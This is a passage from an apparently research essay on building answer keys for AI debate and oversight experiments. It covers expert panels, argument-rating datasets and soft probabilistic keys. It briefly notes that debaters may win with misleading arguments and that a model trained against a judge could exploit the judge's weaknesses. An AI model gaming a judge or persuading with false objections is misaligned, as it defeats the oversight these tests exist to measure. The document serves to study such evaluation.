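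Schaekermann and colleagues required technologists to justify every revised label by citing at least one of 36 guideline rules and indicating how far the recording met the rule's conditions. Disputes were most likely to persist when panel members disagreed about whether particular waveforms were present, especially the slow waves that mark deep sleep. This is partly circular, since someone who labels a stretch as deep sleep will naturally cite slow waves. The reasons show where panel members disagree, but not why two trained people see different things in the same recording.

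A good record also includes the evidence that would change the verdict. *AcuityBench (2026)* includes 217 cases in which emergency physicians disagreed about how urgently a patient needed care. Its adjudicator is asked to state what separates the competing answers and what information would resolve the disagreement. The adjudicator appears to be a language model playing a clinician, so the format is more useful here than the verdicts. A tutoring panel could write that a large randomised trial would settle its disagreement, and the experimenter would know to reopen the item when such a trial was published.

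Some evidence suggests that experts' discussions also help people outside the panel. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment (2020)* reports a test in which ten non-specialist eye-care professionals understood the grounds for a correct diagnosis better after reading the experts' discussion than after only learning which of their own labels were wrong. But a written reason does not prove how the expert reached the verdict, because people can find a rule to cite after deciding.

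### Does agreement mean the panel is right?

Suppose three experts answer two-choice questions independently, and each is right 80% of the time. They are unanimous on 52% of the questions, and their majority is right on about 90%. Now suppose that, after discussion, the other two always adopt the senior member's answer. The panel is then unanimous on every question, but its accuracy falls to 80%.

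Schaekermann and colleagues saw signs of such deference in an in-person pilot session, where the most dominant members, or those who seemed most expert, sometimes swayed the others. They therefore hid names and backgrounds in the main study. Even then, panels that mixed certified and less qualified technologists resolved more of their disputes than uniform panels did. The less qualified members may have made more mistakes that a good reason could correct, or they may have given in more easily. Anonymity also doesn't prevent errors that come from shared training, because experts who learned the same mistaken rule will make the same error without influencing one another.

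One way to test a panel's verdict is to convene another panel. Duggan and colleagues had two separate groups of radiologists examine 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, with three readers from each group assigned to every image. Within a panel, 88% of disagreements ended within two rounds of anonymous written discussion. Agreement between the panels rose much less consistently. The table shows agreement between the panels as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

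| Finding | Panels' majority votes | Panels' verdicts after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm once someone points them out. Counting a fracture as present if any one reader saw it produced as much agreement between panels (0.75) as discussion did. Nodules require more judgment, and discussion did not bring the panels closer to agreement. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, each panel resolved its internal disagreement but the two reached opposite conclusions, so an experimenter using either panel alone would have had a confident answer for the answer key.

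Panels reach more repeatable verdicts on some other tasks. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels graded the same 499 retinal images. The four remote panels' grades closely matched the in-person panel's, with a weighted kappa (another measure of agreement) between 0.92 and 0.96. All the panelists were retina specialists, so even this close agreement can't rule out a shared error.

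Measuring a panel's accuracy requires a standard from outside the panel, which researchers often lack. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the tips of tooth roots, found that in 34 of them the reference was another reading of the same image or had no identifiable source.

Skin cancer is a better test case because a pathologist can examine the tissue. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of image-recognition model on a public collection of skin photographs and found 823 images that all of them misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then independently diagnosed 190 of those images and 80 that every model had classified correctly.

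| Images | Shown | With a majority diagnosis | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models all wrong | 190 | 152 | 45 (29.6%) |
| Models all right | 80 | 74 | 49 (66.2%) |

A majority vote would have given an answer for 80% of the difficult images, and about 70% of those answers would have been wrong. A majority of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis for 58 of the difficult melanomas, and they mistook 18 of these for ordinary moles.

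Faulty labels could produce the same pattern. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for only 254 of the 823 images that the models got wrong, but tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. The other source collections also report high rates of tissue confirmation, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

The dermatologists agreed with one another less on the difficult images than on the others, so their disagreement gave some warning that an image was difficult. The study shows that experts and models failed on the same images, but not that they chose the same wrong diagnosis. It also can't show whether discussion would have helped, because the dermatologists never discussed the images. Discussion probably would not have helped if the photograph lacked the information that the tissue revealed.

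Direct evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed. Schaekermann and colleagues cite experiments in which online workers who exchanged arguments came closer to a known answer than statistical pooling of their votes did. But Carro and colleagues found that letting people discuss their verdicts after a debate did not improve accuracy further. The medical studies suggest that a panel's agreement is most trustworthy when a member changed an answer because of a point the others could verify, such as a measurement or an overlooked fracture.

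### When the panel has seen the AI system's answer

Suppose the wrong debater persuades the judge on 20 questions out of 100, so the judge's true accuracy is 80%. If the experts who set the answer key read the same debates, and the wrong debater also persuades them on 10 of those 20 questions, the experimenter records an accuracy of 90%, because 10 of the judge's wrong answers now match the key.

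Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, provide evidence of how an AI system's contributions can affect an answer key. To find factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, annotators first checked the answers section by section, and GPT-5 then looked for errors they had missed. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed 834 sections, most of which an annotator or GPT-5 had flagged. Each reviewer worked alone, without the discussion a full panel would have. Two medical experts reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

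Medical experts gave an initial verdict, read comments from annotators and GPT-5, then answered again. In 12% of the initial judgments, an expert wanted to do more research. After reading the comments, the experts labelled nearly all of these sections as errors. In another 8% of judgments, they switched from "no error" to "error". The comments may well have been right, but they came from reviewers who had flagged a problem, so the experts read arguments for only one side. An error recorded at either step counted in the final label, so comments could add errors to the answer key but never remove them. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could have too much influence.

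They then scored several AI runs against the key that included the medical experts' verdicts. Precision is the share of flagged sections that the key also lists as errors, and recall is the share of the key's errors that the run flagged.

| Run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 run whose comments the experts read | 90% | 71% |
| Nine fresh runs of GPT-5 (median) | 82% | 67% |
| Nine runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash (median) | 83% | 59% |

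The same model with the same prompt lost eight points of precision when it had not helped to build the answer key. Persuasion may not be the cause, because no expert had reviewed the sections that only a fresh run flagged, and the key listed them as correct by default. Either way, the run that helped to build the key had an advantage over its competitors.

Keeping AI out entirely also has a drawback. An individual annotator found only about 21% of the errors in that key, and GPT-5 flagged many of the rest. To get this help, an experimenter could use a model that is not in the test and show the experts arguments for both answers. That model may still make the same mistakes as the debaters if their training data is similar.

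Contamination is harder to notice when researchers use the AI system to decide which items need a panel. The eye-disease study *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* treated the shared grade as correct on unadjudicated images where the algorithm and the local grader agreed, so both got credit even if both had missed the disease. The skin-image results show that experts and models can fail on the same cases. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, some studies with a single human grader called in an adjudicator only where the AI system and the grader disagreed. With two possible answers, this can only raise the system's score, because the adjudicator may overturn the human in the system's favour but nobody rechecks the cases already marked correct for the system.

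The order of work can prevent some of this. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis (2026)*, two specialists review a case separately and agree on a diagnosis. They then look at the ward's diagnosis, and only then score an AI model's diagnosis. In a debate experiment, the panel would likewise commit to its verdict before reading any transcript. If a debate later convinces the experts that they were wrong, they can record a second verdict beside the original. The experimenter would score the judge against the original verdict and report the reversals separately. This keeps the debates from influencing the answer key, but known errors stay in the key until another panel that has not read the debates can review them.

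### When to leave an item unresolved

Panels differ in how they handle disagreements that remain after discussion. Duggan and colleagues settled theirs by majority vote, which gave them a complete answer key that no longer showed which entries were doubtful. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records (2026)*, a senior haematologist decided the cases on which two annotators differed. The researchers dropped any case on which the haematologist also abstained, so the test lost some of the questions that were hardest to settle.

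*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer (2026)* keeps contested questions. Twenty senior physicians from six specialties reviewed 40 cases, and 116 items were still unresolved before the third round. Items went to that round if, for example, no answer had a strict majority or the physicians disagreed about safety. The panel recorded a "reasonable disagreement" only if more than one strategy had a clinical basis and those strategies could all remain acceptable together. A lone objection without a medical reason would not qualify.

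An oversight testbed could adopt a similar rule. The tutoring panel should leave its item open if the three dissenters have answered every factual correction and the majority can't identify anything the dissenters overlooked. It should also leave the item open if a second panel reaches the opposite verdict from the same studies. Missing evidence needs a separate label, since the experts may all agree that they can't tell. In the skin study, for example, the dermatologists found 18 of the 270 photographs too blurred or poor to diagnose. If the remaining disagreement is about whether the gain is worth the money, the panel can record which values lead to which answer, but its expertise in education doesn't give it the authority to choose between them.

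These precautions are expensive. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical experts $130 an hour. If five experts at that rate each spent two hours on each of 100 questions, the answer key would cost $130,000, and a second panel to check it would double the bill. Reviewing only the questions on which the experts' first answers differ would save money, but it would miss the mistakes they share. A cheaper check is to send the second panel a random sample of questions that includes some on which the first panel agreed.

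An unresolved item has no single answer to score a judge's verdict against. The experimenter can still use it, for instance by recording the split of votes as a probability, or by having experts rate the arguments, as experts have done with critiques of philosophical positions.

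## Can a test score the arguments and leave the conclusion open?

The ten experts who split seven to three over the tutoring programme may still agree about particular objections. All ten might accept that the larger study has a serious weakness, because families volunteered for the tutoring and their children might have improved anyway. They might also agree that worries about later years are irrelevant if the claim is only about the first year. An experimenter could then test whether a debate helps the judge see which objections matter, without deciding whether the programme works.

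Cooper and colleagues built their dataset around this idea, in a paper dated September 2025 and released in July 2026. They argue that on philosophical questions, people agree more easily on how good an argument is than on which conclusion is right, especially when they can see what the argument responds to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that our intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory struggles when the amount of good at stake is infinite. A utilitarian and a critic could agree that Bob's point about intuitions is more central and his point about infinity is harder to dispute. They could also agree that the point about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

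They support this thesis partly with informal observations. Few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. A narrower task also fits the thesis, since an expert can reject a bad counterexample to a definition without knowing the right definition. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), five expert annotators and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both judged many model-written counterexamples invalid.

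### A rubric for objections

Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what the critique states is true;
- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning;
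- dead weight: how much of the text adds nothing to the argument;
- single issue: whether the critique keeps to one point;
- overall quality.

One position is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. The argument for it has two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, although both premises seem only to describe Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

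One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it full marks for centrality, since the argument would collapse if that premise were a moral claim. They gave it only 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a reader can accept it without thinking that Bertie has any duty. Another critique is that the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, is a moral claim because it implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1, and gave the first 0, 0 and 0.05.

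Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a test that scored only conclusions would give them the same score. The older model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique an overall score of 0.9, one of its largest errors on the dataset.

Multiplying strength by centrality gives roughly the share of the position that a critique refutes. Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they score models, because raters often can't tell which claim a critique is attacking. For one critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, four raters' strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35.

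The rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority. A critique gets a strength of 0 if its only point is that most philosophers reject a theory. On a contested question, a debater therefore can't score well just by reporting which side has more experts.

### From ratings to a score

A model may rate every critique too high and still order them correctly. Cooper and colleagues therefore rank models mainly by how well they order critiques of the same position. For each pair, the loss is zero if the model gives the higher rating to the same critique as the human did. If the model rates the other critique higher, the loss is the gap between the two human ratings, and if it rates them equally, the loss is half that gap. They average the losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

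Suppose the position is that tutoring raised mathematics scores in its first year, because pupils in the larger study gained more than others did. With invented ratings:

| Objection | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The families volunteered, so these pupils might have gained more anyway | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The study covered only two year groups | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The gain may fade after the tutoring stops | 0.1 | 0.7 |

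The judge correctly puts the objection about volunteering above the one about year groups, so that pair adds no loss. But the judge puts the objection about fading above both, which adds losses of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The average loss over the three pairs is (0 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.30. Ordering the objections at random would give an average loss of about 0.23, so this judge did worse than guessing.

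On the real dataset, random ratings had a loss of 0.173. GPT-5 did best of the 2025 models at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o had 0.146. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Newer models probably do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from the same project, reports 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8, but on a small evaluation that isn't directly comparable.

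### How far the raters agree

The 2025 dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper gave 946 of them. Only 279 positions have two or more rated critiques, which limits how much of the dataset the ranking loss can use. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. The dataset isn't public, but researchers can request access.

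To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two others rated part of the set. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

| Ratings | Average distance from the final mean |
|---|---|
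| Raters before discussion | 0.081–0.127 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058–0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Half of this distance comes from the gap in overall scores. For critiques that are reasonably clear, the other half comes from gaps on the other dimensions. The comparison favours the human raters, because their ratings make up the final mean and GPT-5 had no chance to discuss anything.

Discussion can produce agreement through conformity, but one result suggests that conformity wasn't the main cause here. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked most of her own, and their distance from the eventual mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult ratings from the best AI judges while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than the second look did. She may also have argued well in the meetings and pulled the mean towards her own view.

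Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion brought the ratings within 0.3 of each other in nearly all these cases, but three disagreements stayed large. In one of those, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique addresses the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. It compares a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling the raters found the comparison.

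The remaining dispute was about a proposal to relocate households so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken that right into account.

The thesis compares how far raters agree about an argument's strength with how far they agree about its conclusion, but the test measured only the first. Cooper and colleagues do mention one critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on, even though they took opposite sides on whether its conclusion was correct. This fits the thesis, but a convincing test would need many such cases.

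### Marking where a solution goes wrong

On technical problems, an expert can often mark the step at which a solution fails, which is more exact than rating an objection. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of worked solutions marked in this way, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. The aim is to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found what is wrong with it.

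One of the datasets uses 191 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each question has a correct solution in numbered steps and a deliberately deceptive one. Specialists, most with doctorates, revised many of the deceptive solutions so that a non-expert with internet access might believe them. The dataset also records the first wrong step. Recchia and colleagues then prompted models to classify each solution as correct or flawed and to identify any error.

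| Model | Verdict score (F1) | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions with the marked error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 75% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.700 | 92% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 0.695 | 96% | 62% |

F1 balances the share of correct solutions that a model accepts against the share of its acceptances that are right. By this measure, the three models' verdicts were about equally good, but GPT-4o identified far fewer of the errors. This is partly because it accepted more of the flawed solutions. Even among those it rejected, it identified the marked error at most 55% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% for o3-mini. So all three models rejected many solutions without finding the flaw that experts had marked. (Another Claude model decided whether a description matched the expert's, which may have introduced some bias.)

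An argument can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In the programming dataset, GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against 648 solutions. Expert programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict. Such problems are hard to describe consistently. In a later version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that on arguments of this kind, a human expert's description of the problem matched the reference only 26% of the time. The best model's description matched 40% of the time. Scoring a judge's reasons would therefore require several experts' descriptions, to avoid penalising a judge who found a different real fault.

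FindTheFlaws mostly avoids contested questions. Recchia and colleagues labelled a sentence in the law and surgery solutions ambiguous when only one reviewer objected to it, and they left such sentences out of the scoring, which removed about 20% of the sentences. They also set aside 97 of 319 medical questions because neither of two clinicians chose the answer in the key. The dataset can show whether a judge finds a known error, but it provides little evidence about arguments on which experts differ.

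### Scoring a debate with either dataset

To score a debate by its arguments, an experimenter could first have experts rate the three objections to the tutoring claim. A judge would read the claim and rate the same objections. After one debater defended the claim and the other attacked it, the judge would rate the objections again.

Suppose the attacker argues that the gain may fade, and the defender replies that the claim covers only the first year. The judge lowers the rating of that objection from 0.7 to 0.3 and leaves the other ratings unchanged. The only pair still in the wrong order is the objection about fading and the one about year groups, so the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07. This counts as an improvement whether or not the programme raised scores, and whichever debater the judge thinks won. Other judges would rate the same objections before and after a consultancy,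 and the experimenter would compare the two improvements.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to use a fixed list of objections or let debaters write their own. Experts can rate a fixed list before any debate takes place, but the test then can't show whether debaters come up with good objections themselves. If debaters write their own, experts must rate the objections afterwards, without knowing who won. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short position. At ten minutes each, one expert would need about 333 hours to rate four new objections from each of 500 debates.

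The same ratings could partly replace the agent score difference, which is undefined when nobody knows the true answer. The experimenter would give some attackers strong objections and others weak ones, then measure how much more often the strong objections win. If a fluent debater wins as often with a weak objection as with a strong one, the protocol gives a model little reason to look for better arguments.

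With FindTheFlaws, one debater would defend a flawed solution and the other would attack it. The judge would give a verdict and name the first wrong step. Suppose the judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but names the step the experts marked in only 50. A test that scored only the verdict would record 80% accuracy on these solutions. In the other 30 rejections, the attacker may have won with a false objection, although someone would have to check whether the judge had found an error the experts hadn't marked. Recchia and colleagues suggest that if judges become less accurate on harder questions, the experts' marks could also show whether the judges are merely more confused or the debaters are relying more on misleading arguments.

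Neither group reports scoring a debate this way. Recchia and colleagues tested models as critics working alone, and Cooper and colleagues tested them as raters. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also tested models as raters, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) did so on up to 747 of the human-written critiques. The case for using either dataset to evaluate debate therefore rests on how well people and models assess written arguments. There is no evidence yet on whether debate improves those assessments.

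### Whose standards, and what they show

Cooper gave about 65% of the ratings in the 2025 dataset, and four of the six raters co-wrote the paper. People who work together may share ideas about what makes a good argument, so their agreement may partly reflect those shared ideas. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. They also say that differences over conclusions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but a group that already shared many conclusions would find the same thing.

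An experimenter could check this on the tutoring question by having the seven experts who say yes and the three who say no rate the objections separately. If the two groups gave similar ratings, the thesis would hold for that question, and the experimenter could use the ratings as a standard. If each group gave low ratings to the objections against its own view, the ratings would show little more than which answer each expert favors.

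Writing style can also reveal a critique's quality. In this dataset, the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well by recognising the author. Cooper and colleagues hid the source from raters, except in some early ratings, but admit that a reader can often tell when a model wrote a critique.

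*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests this concern by training a Qwen model on the human ratings. In one held-out set of critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. The trained model still did better than the untrained one on reworded critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised their wording. On Mandarin translations it did worse than the untrained model in two of five trials, although longer training seemed to help. According to the follow-up, some superficial cues may survive rewording, and a model trained to get high scores from such a judge would probably find ways to exploit its weaknesses. In a debate between two copies of the same model, though, style would be less of a clue to which side had the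 better argument.

Some ratings still depend on the conclusion. If a position rests entirely on the existence of God and the critique simply denies it, a rater can't score the critique without taking a side. Cooper and colleagues accept this and say their own intuitions influenced some ratings, even though they tried to consider what other people would find intuitive. An experimenter could drop such items, but that would again remove some of the most contested questions. DTBench, another test from the same team, keeps contested questions in a separate set. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, it has 407 decision-theory questions with objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions measure which choices a model favours in disputed cases, and they don't count towards its accuracy.

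The question of whether tutoring is worth the money would be difficult in the same way. Under the rubric, an objection that the district could spend the money on something else should score close to zero, because anyone proposing the programme already knows that. An objection that the same money would pay for music lessons is more specific, but raters who care more about music may still find it stronger than other raters do.

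Even perfect ratings of the arguments would not guarantee a true conclusion. Cooper and colleagues reply that people typically reach conclusions on philosophical questions by constructing and weighing arguments. That is a reason to want judges who can assess arguments, but it doesn't show that such judges will reach the right answer. Two experts could give every objection the same rating and still disagree about whether the objections together outweigh the evidence for the programme. Similarly, a judge could rank all the objections correctly and then report a probability of either 5% or 95%.

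The better answer may also be harder to defend. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to argue for the most likely next word in a document. It may predict the word from many statistical patterns that it can't put into an argument, while a less likely word is easy to justify. A judge who assessed the arguments perfectly would then choose the wrong word.

On settled questions, experimenters can have judges both rate objections and give a probability for the answer. If judges with a lower ranking loss also have better Brier scores, that would support using argument ratings where no answer exists. But GPT-4o's verdict score was close to those of models that identified many more of the errors, which suggests that the connection between the two skills can be weak. Experimenters can't measure the connection on contested questions, so they would have to assume that what they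 found on settled questions still holds.

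## Can the key be a probability instead of a single answer?

If the tutoring panel stays divided after its discussion, the experimenter can enter "70%" in the answer key instead of "yes". This makes it a soft key, which gives each possible answer a probability or a share of expert opinion. The question stays in the testbed, and the experimenter can score any judge who reports a probability. The meaning of the score depends on whether the 70% is the probability that the answer is "yes" or the share of experts who chose "yes".

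### Three numbers that look alike

An entry of 70% could be any of these:

- the share of experts who answer "yes";
- the average probability that the experts give to "yes";
- an estimate of the chance that "yes" is true.

The share of experts who say "yes" can easily differ from the average probability that experts give to "yes". Suppose seven of ten experts say "yes" and each gives it a 60% chance of being right, while the other three say "no" and each give "yes" a 10% chance. The share is 70%, but the average probability is (7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1) / 10 = 45%. The same ten experts therefore produce a key that favours "yes" if it uses the share and "no" if it uses the average.

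To get the third number from a vote, the experimenter has to assume how often experts are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, each expert is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Three of the yes votes cancel the three no votes, and each of the other four multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which gives odds of about 30 to 1, or a 97% chance of "yes". If the experts all rely on the same two studies, their mistakes aren't independent and the chance could be far lower. The experimenter can still record a share for the other half of the tutoring question, whether the gain is worth the money, but there may be no fact for the third number to estimate.

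The chance that an answer is right is easy to confuse with the share of experts who chose it. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on AI diagnosis of endometriosis, proposes labels that give the likelihood that a patient has the disease. It then suggests that, when three radiologists interpret a scan differently, the label could record the distribution of their opinions. If two of the three see the disease, the label would be 67%. But the patient has a 67% chance of having it only if two-thirds of the patients whose scans split radiologists this way have the disease.

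### Scoring a judge against a soft key

Imagine drawing one expert at random and scoring the judge against that expert's answer. Let *q* be the share of experts who say yes and *r* the judge's reported probability. The expert says yes with probability *q*, which gives the judge a Brier score (lower is better) of (*r* − 1)², and otherwise the score is *r*². On average the judge scores

*q*(*r* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*qr* + *q* = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

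The first term is the judge's squared distance from the key. The second depends only on how divided the experts are, so it is the same for every judge. For the tutoring question, *q* = 0.7 and the second term is 0.21.

| Judge's report | Distance term | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A judge scores best by reporting 0.7, and one who is certain of the majority's answer scores worse than one who reports 0.5. A key that recorded only the majority's "yes" would have given the certain judge a perfect score.

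The same algebra works whether *q* is an average confidence or the chance that "yes" is true, so an experimenter who confuses the two can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

A soft key also gives less noisy scores than waiting for an event. With delayed resolution, detecting a 10-point error near even odds took about 784 questions, mainly because each outcome is either 1 or 0. If the experimenter instead averages the answers of *n* independently drawn experts on each question, the number of questions falls by a factor of *n*, to about 78 with ten experts. But the scores then measure how close judges come to expert opinion rather than to what happened.

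### How many experts the key needs

If 70% of all qualified experts would say yes, the share who say yes in a small sample may be quite different. The standard error of the sample share is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the share among all qualified experts and *n* is the number sampled.

| Experts asked | Standard error at *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

Three experts drawn from this population all agree 37% of the time, and the soft key is then 1 or 0, just as a hard key would be.

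Even ten experts can be too few to compare two judges on one question. Suppose one judge reports a 50% probability of yes after consultancy, and another reports 80% after debate. The debate judge scores better whenever the key is above 65%, the midpoint of the two reports. If seven of the ten experts vote yes, the key is 70% and the debate judge scores better. If one of the seven switches to no, the key falls to 60% and the consultancy judge scores better. These reversals tend to average out over many questions, provided the sample of experts isn't biased. The formula doesn't account for bias, and an experimenter who invites economists may get a different split from one who invites teachers.

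### A hundred labels for each question

The best-known attempt to measure such shares precisely is ChaosNLI. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of its 4,645 items, or 464,500 in all. For two-thirds of the items, people read a short context and a statement, then say whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For the other third, they choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

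The items from two of the three sources were ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. In one, the context describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement says she is listening to music. Three of the original five called this definitely correct, but 93 of the hundred new annotators said it was neither correct nor incorrect. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items from one source and 32% from the other. Other items stayed split. When the context described a person gliding under a huge parachute, 50 people agreed that the person was "falling to safety" and 50 thought the context left it open.

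The disagreement was not mainly due to carelessness. Nie and colleagues regularly tested workers on items with near-unanimous answers and blocked those who did badly. They also had new workers relabel 200 items from each source. The shares of workers choosing each answer differed between the two groups of 100 by only 0.04 to 0.07, on a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). The best models of the time were at least 0.21 from the human shares, and on one of the three sources no model did better than giving every answer equal probability. On the other measure of distance, DistilBERT came closest to the human shares on two of the sources, although it was the least accurate model there at predicting the majority's answer. Predicting the majority's answer and predicting how people divide therefore seem to be different skills.

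Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the labels. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses them in work on aligning models with ambiguous labels, and *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses them to test whether a model's probabilities match the spread of human answers.

ChaosNLI shows that the share of people who hold an opinion can be stable and repeatable, and that asking five people often isn't enough to find it. It doesn't show that this share is the right standard for a disputed fact in an oversight testbed. The labellers were crowdworkers who typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item, and the items were about how people understand ordinary sentences. If half of readers take a phrase one way and half the other, the split is a large part of what there is to know about its meaning, but whether tutoring raised test scores doesn't depend on how anyone reads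 the studies.

### Soft keys from doctors

A hundred experts per question is rarely affordable, so medical researchers have tried using a few. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied AI systems that choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had each listed the conditions they thought possible, with a confidence for each. The confidence values weren't comparable from one dermatologist to another, so the researchers used only the order in which each dermatologist ranked the conditions. Any key that averages confidence faces the same problem, since one expert's "4 out of 5" may be another's "3".

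The usual method gives a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adds up the weights for each condition and keeps the one with the highest total. Stutz and colleagues point out that this hides two kinds of uncertainty. The case may be ambiguous, so that even a very large group of dermatologists would stay divided, or there may be too few opinions to tell what a large group would say. They therefore used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the opinions they had, scored each AI system against every set, and looked at how much its scores varied.

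In one case, six dermatologists mostly listed a hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels), a melanoma or both, and the generated keys varied in which of the two was more likely. One AI system left melanoma out of its three suggestions, which included the top condition in 70% of the keys under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second system listed both conditions, and its suggestions included the top one in nearly all the keys.

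The top condition was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. The systems' overall accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable keys, and scoring against a single best guess usually overstated their performance. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), a related skin-condition study, found a similar effect in systems that return a set of possible diagnoses. It used a voted label to make the sets large enough to cover the answer 72% of the time, but their coverage of the experts' own diagnoses fell short of that by 10% on average.

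The quality of the spread depends on the model that generates it. The experimenter must choose a number for how much to trust the dermatologists, and Stutz and colleagues tried a range because nobody knows the right value. They also warn that even with unlimited dermatologists, the estimate might not converge on the true probabilities, because the model's assumptions about how dermatologists answer may be wrong.

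### Why experts score badly on divided questions

A soft key keeps a divided question in the test, but the experimenter may not learn much from it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hard key set by majority vote. If 60% of experts agree with the majority on a question, another expert who behaves like the rest has a 60% chance of matching the key. On 100 such questions, that expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the key on 80 or more.

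Five radiologists set the key for 500 chest X-rays, and three others took the test. The three matched the key about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

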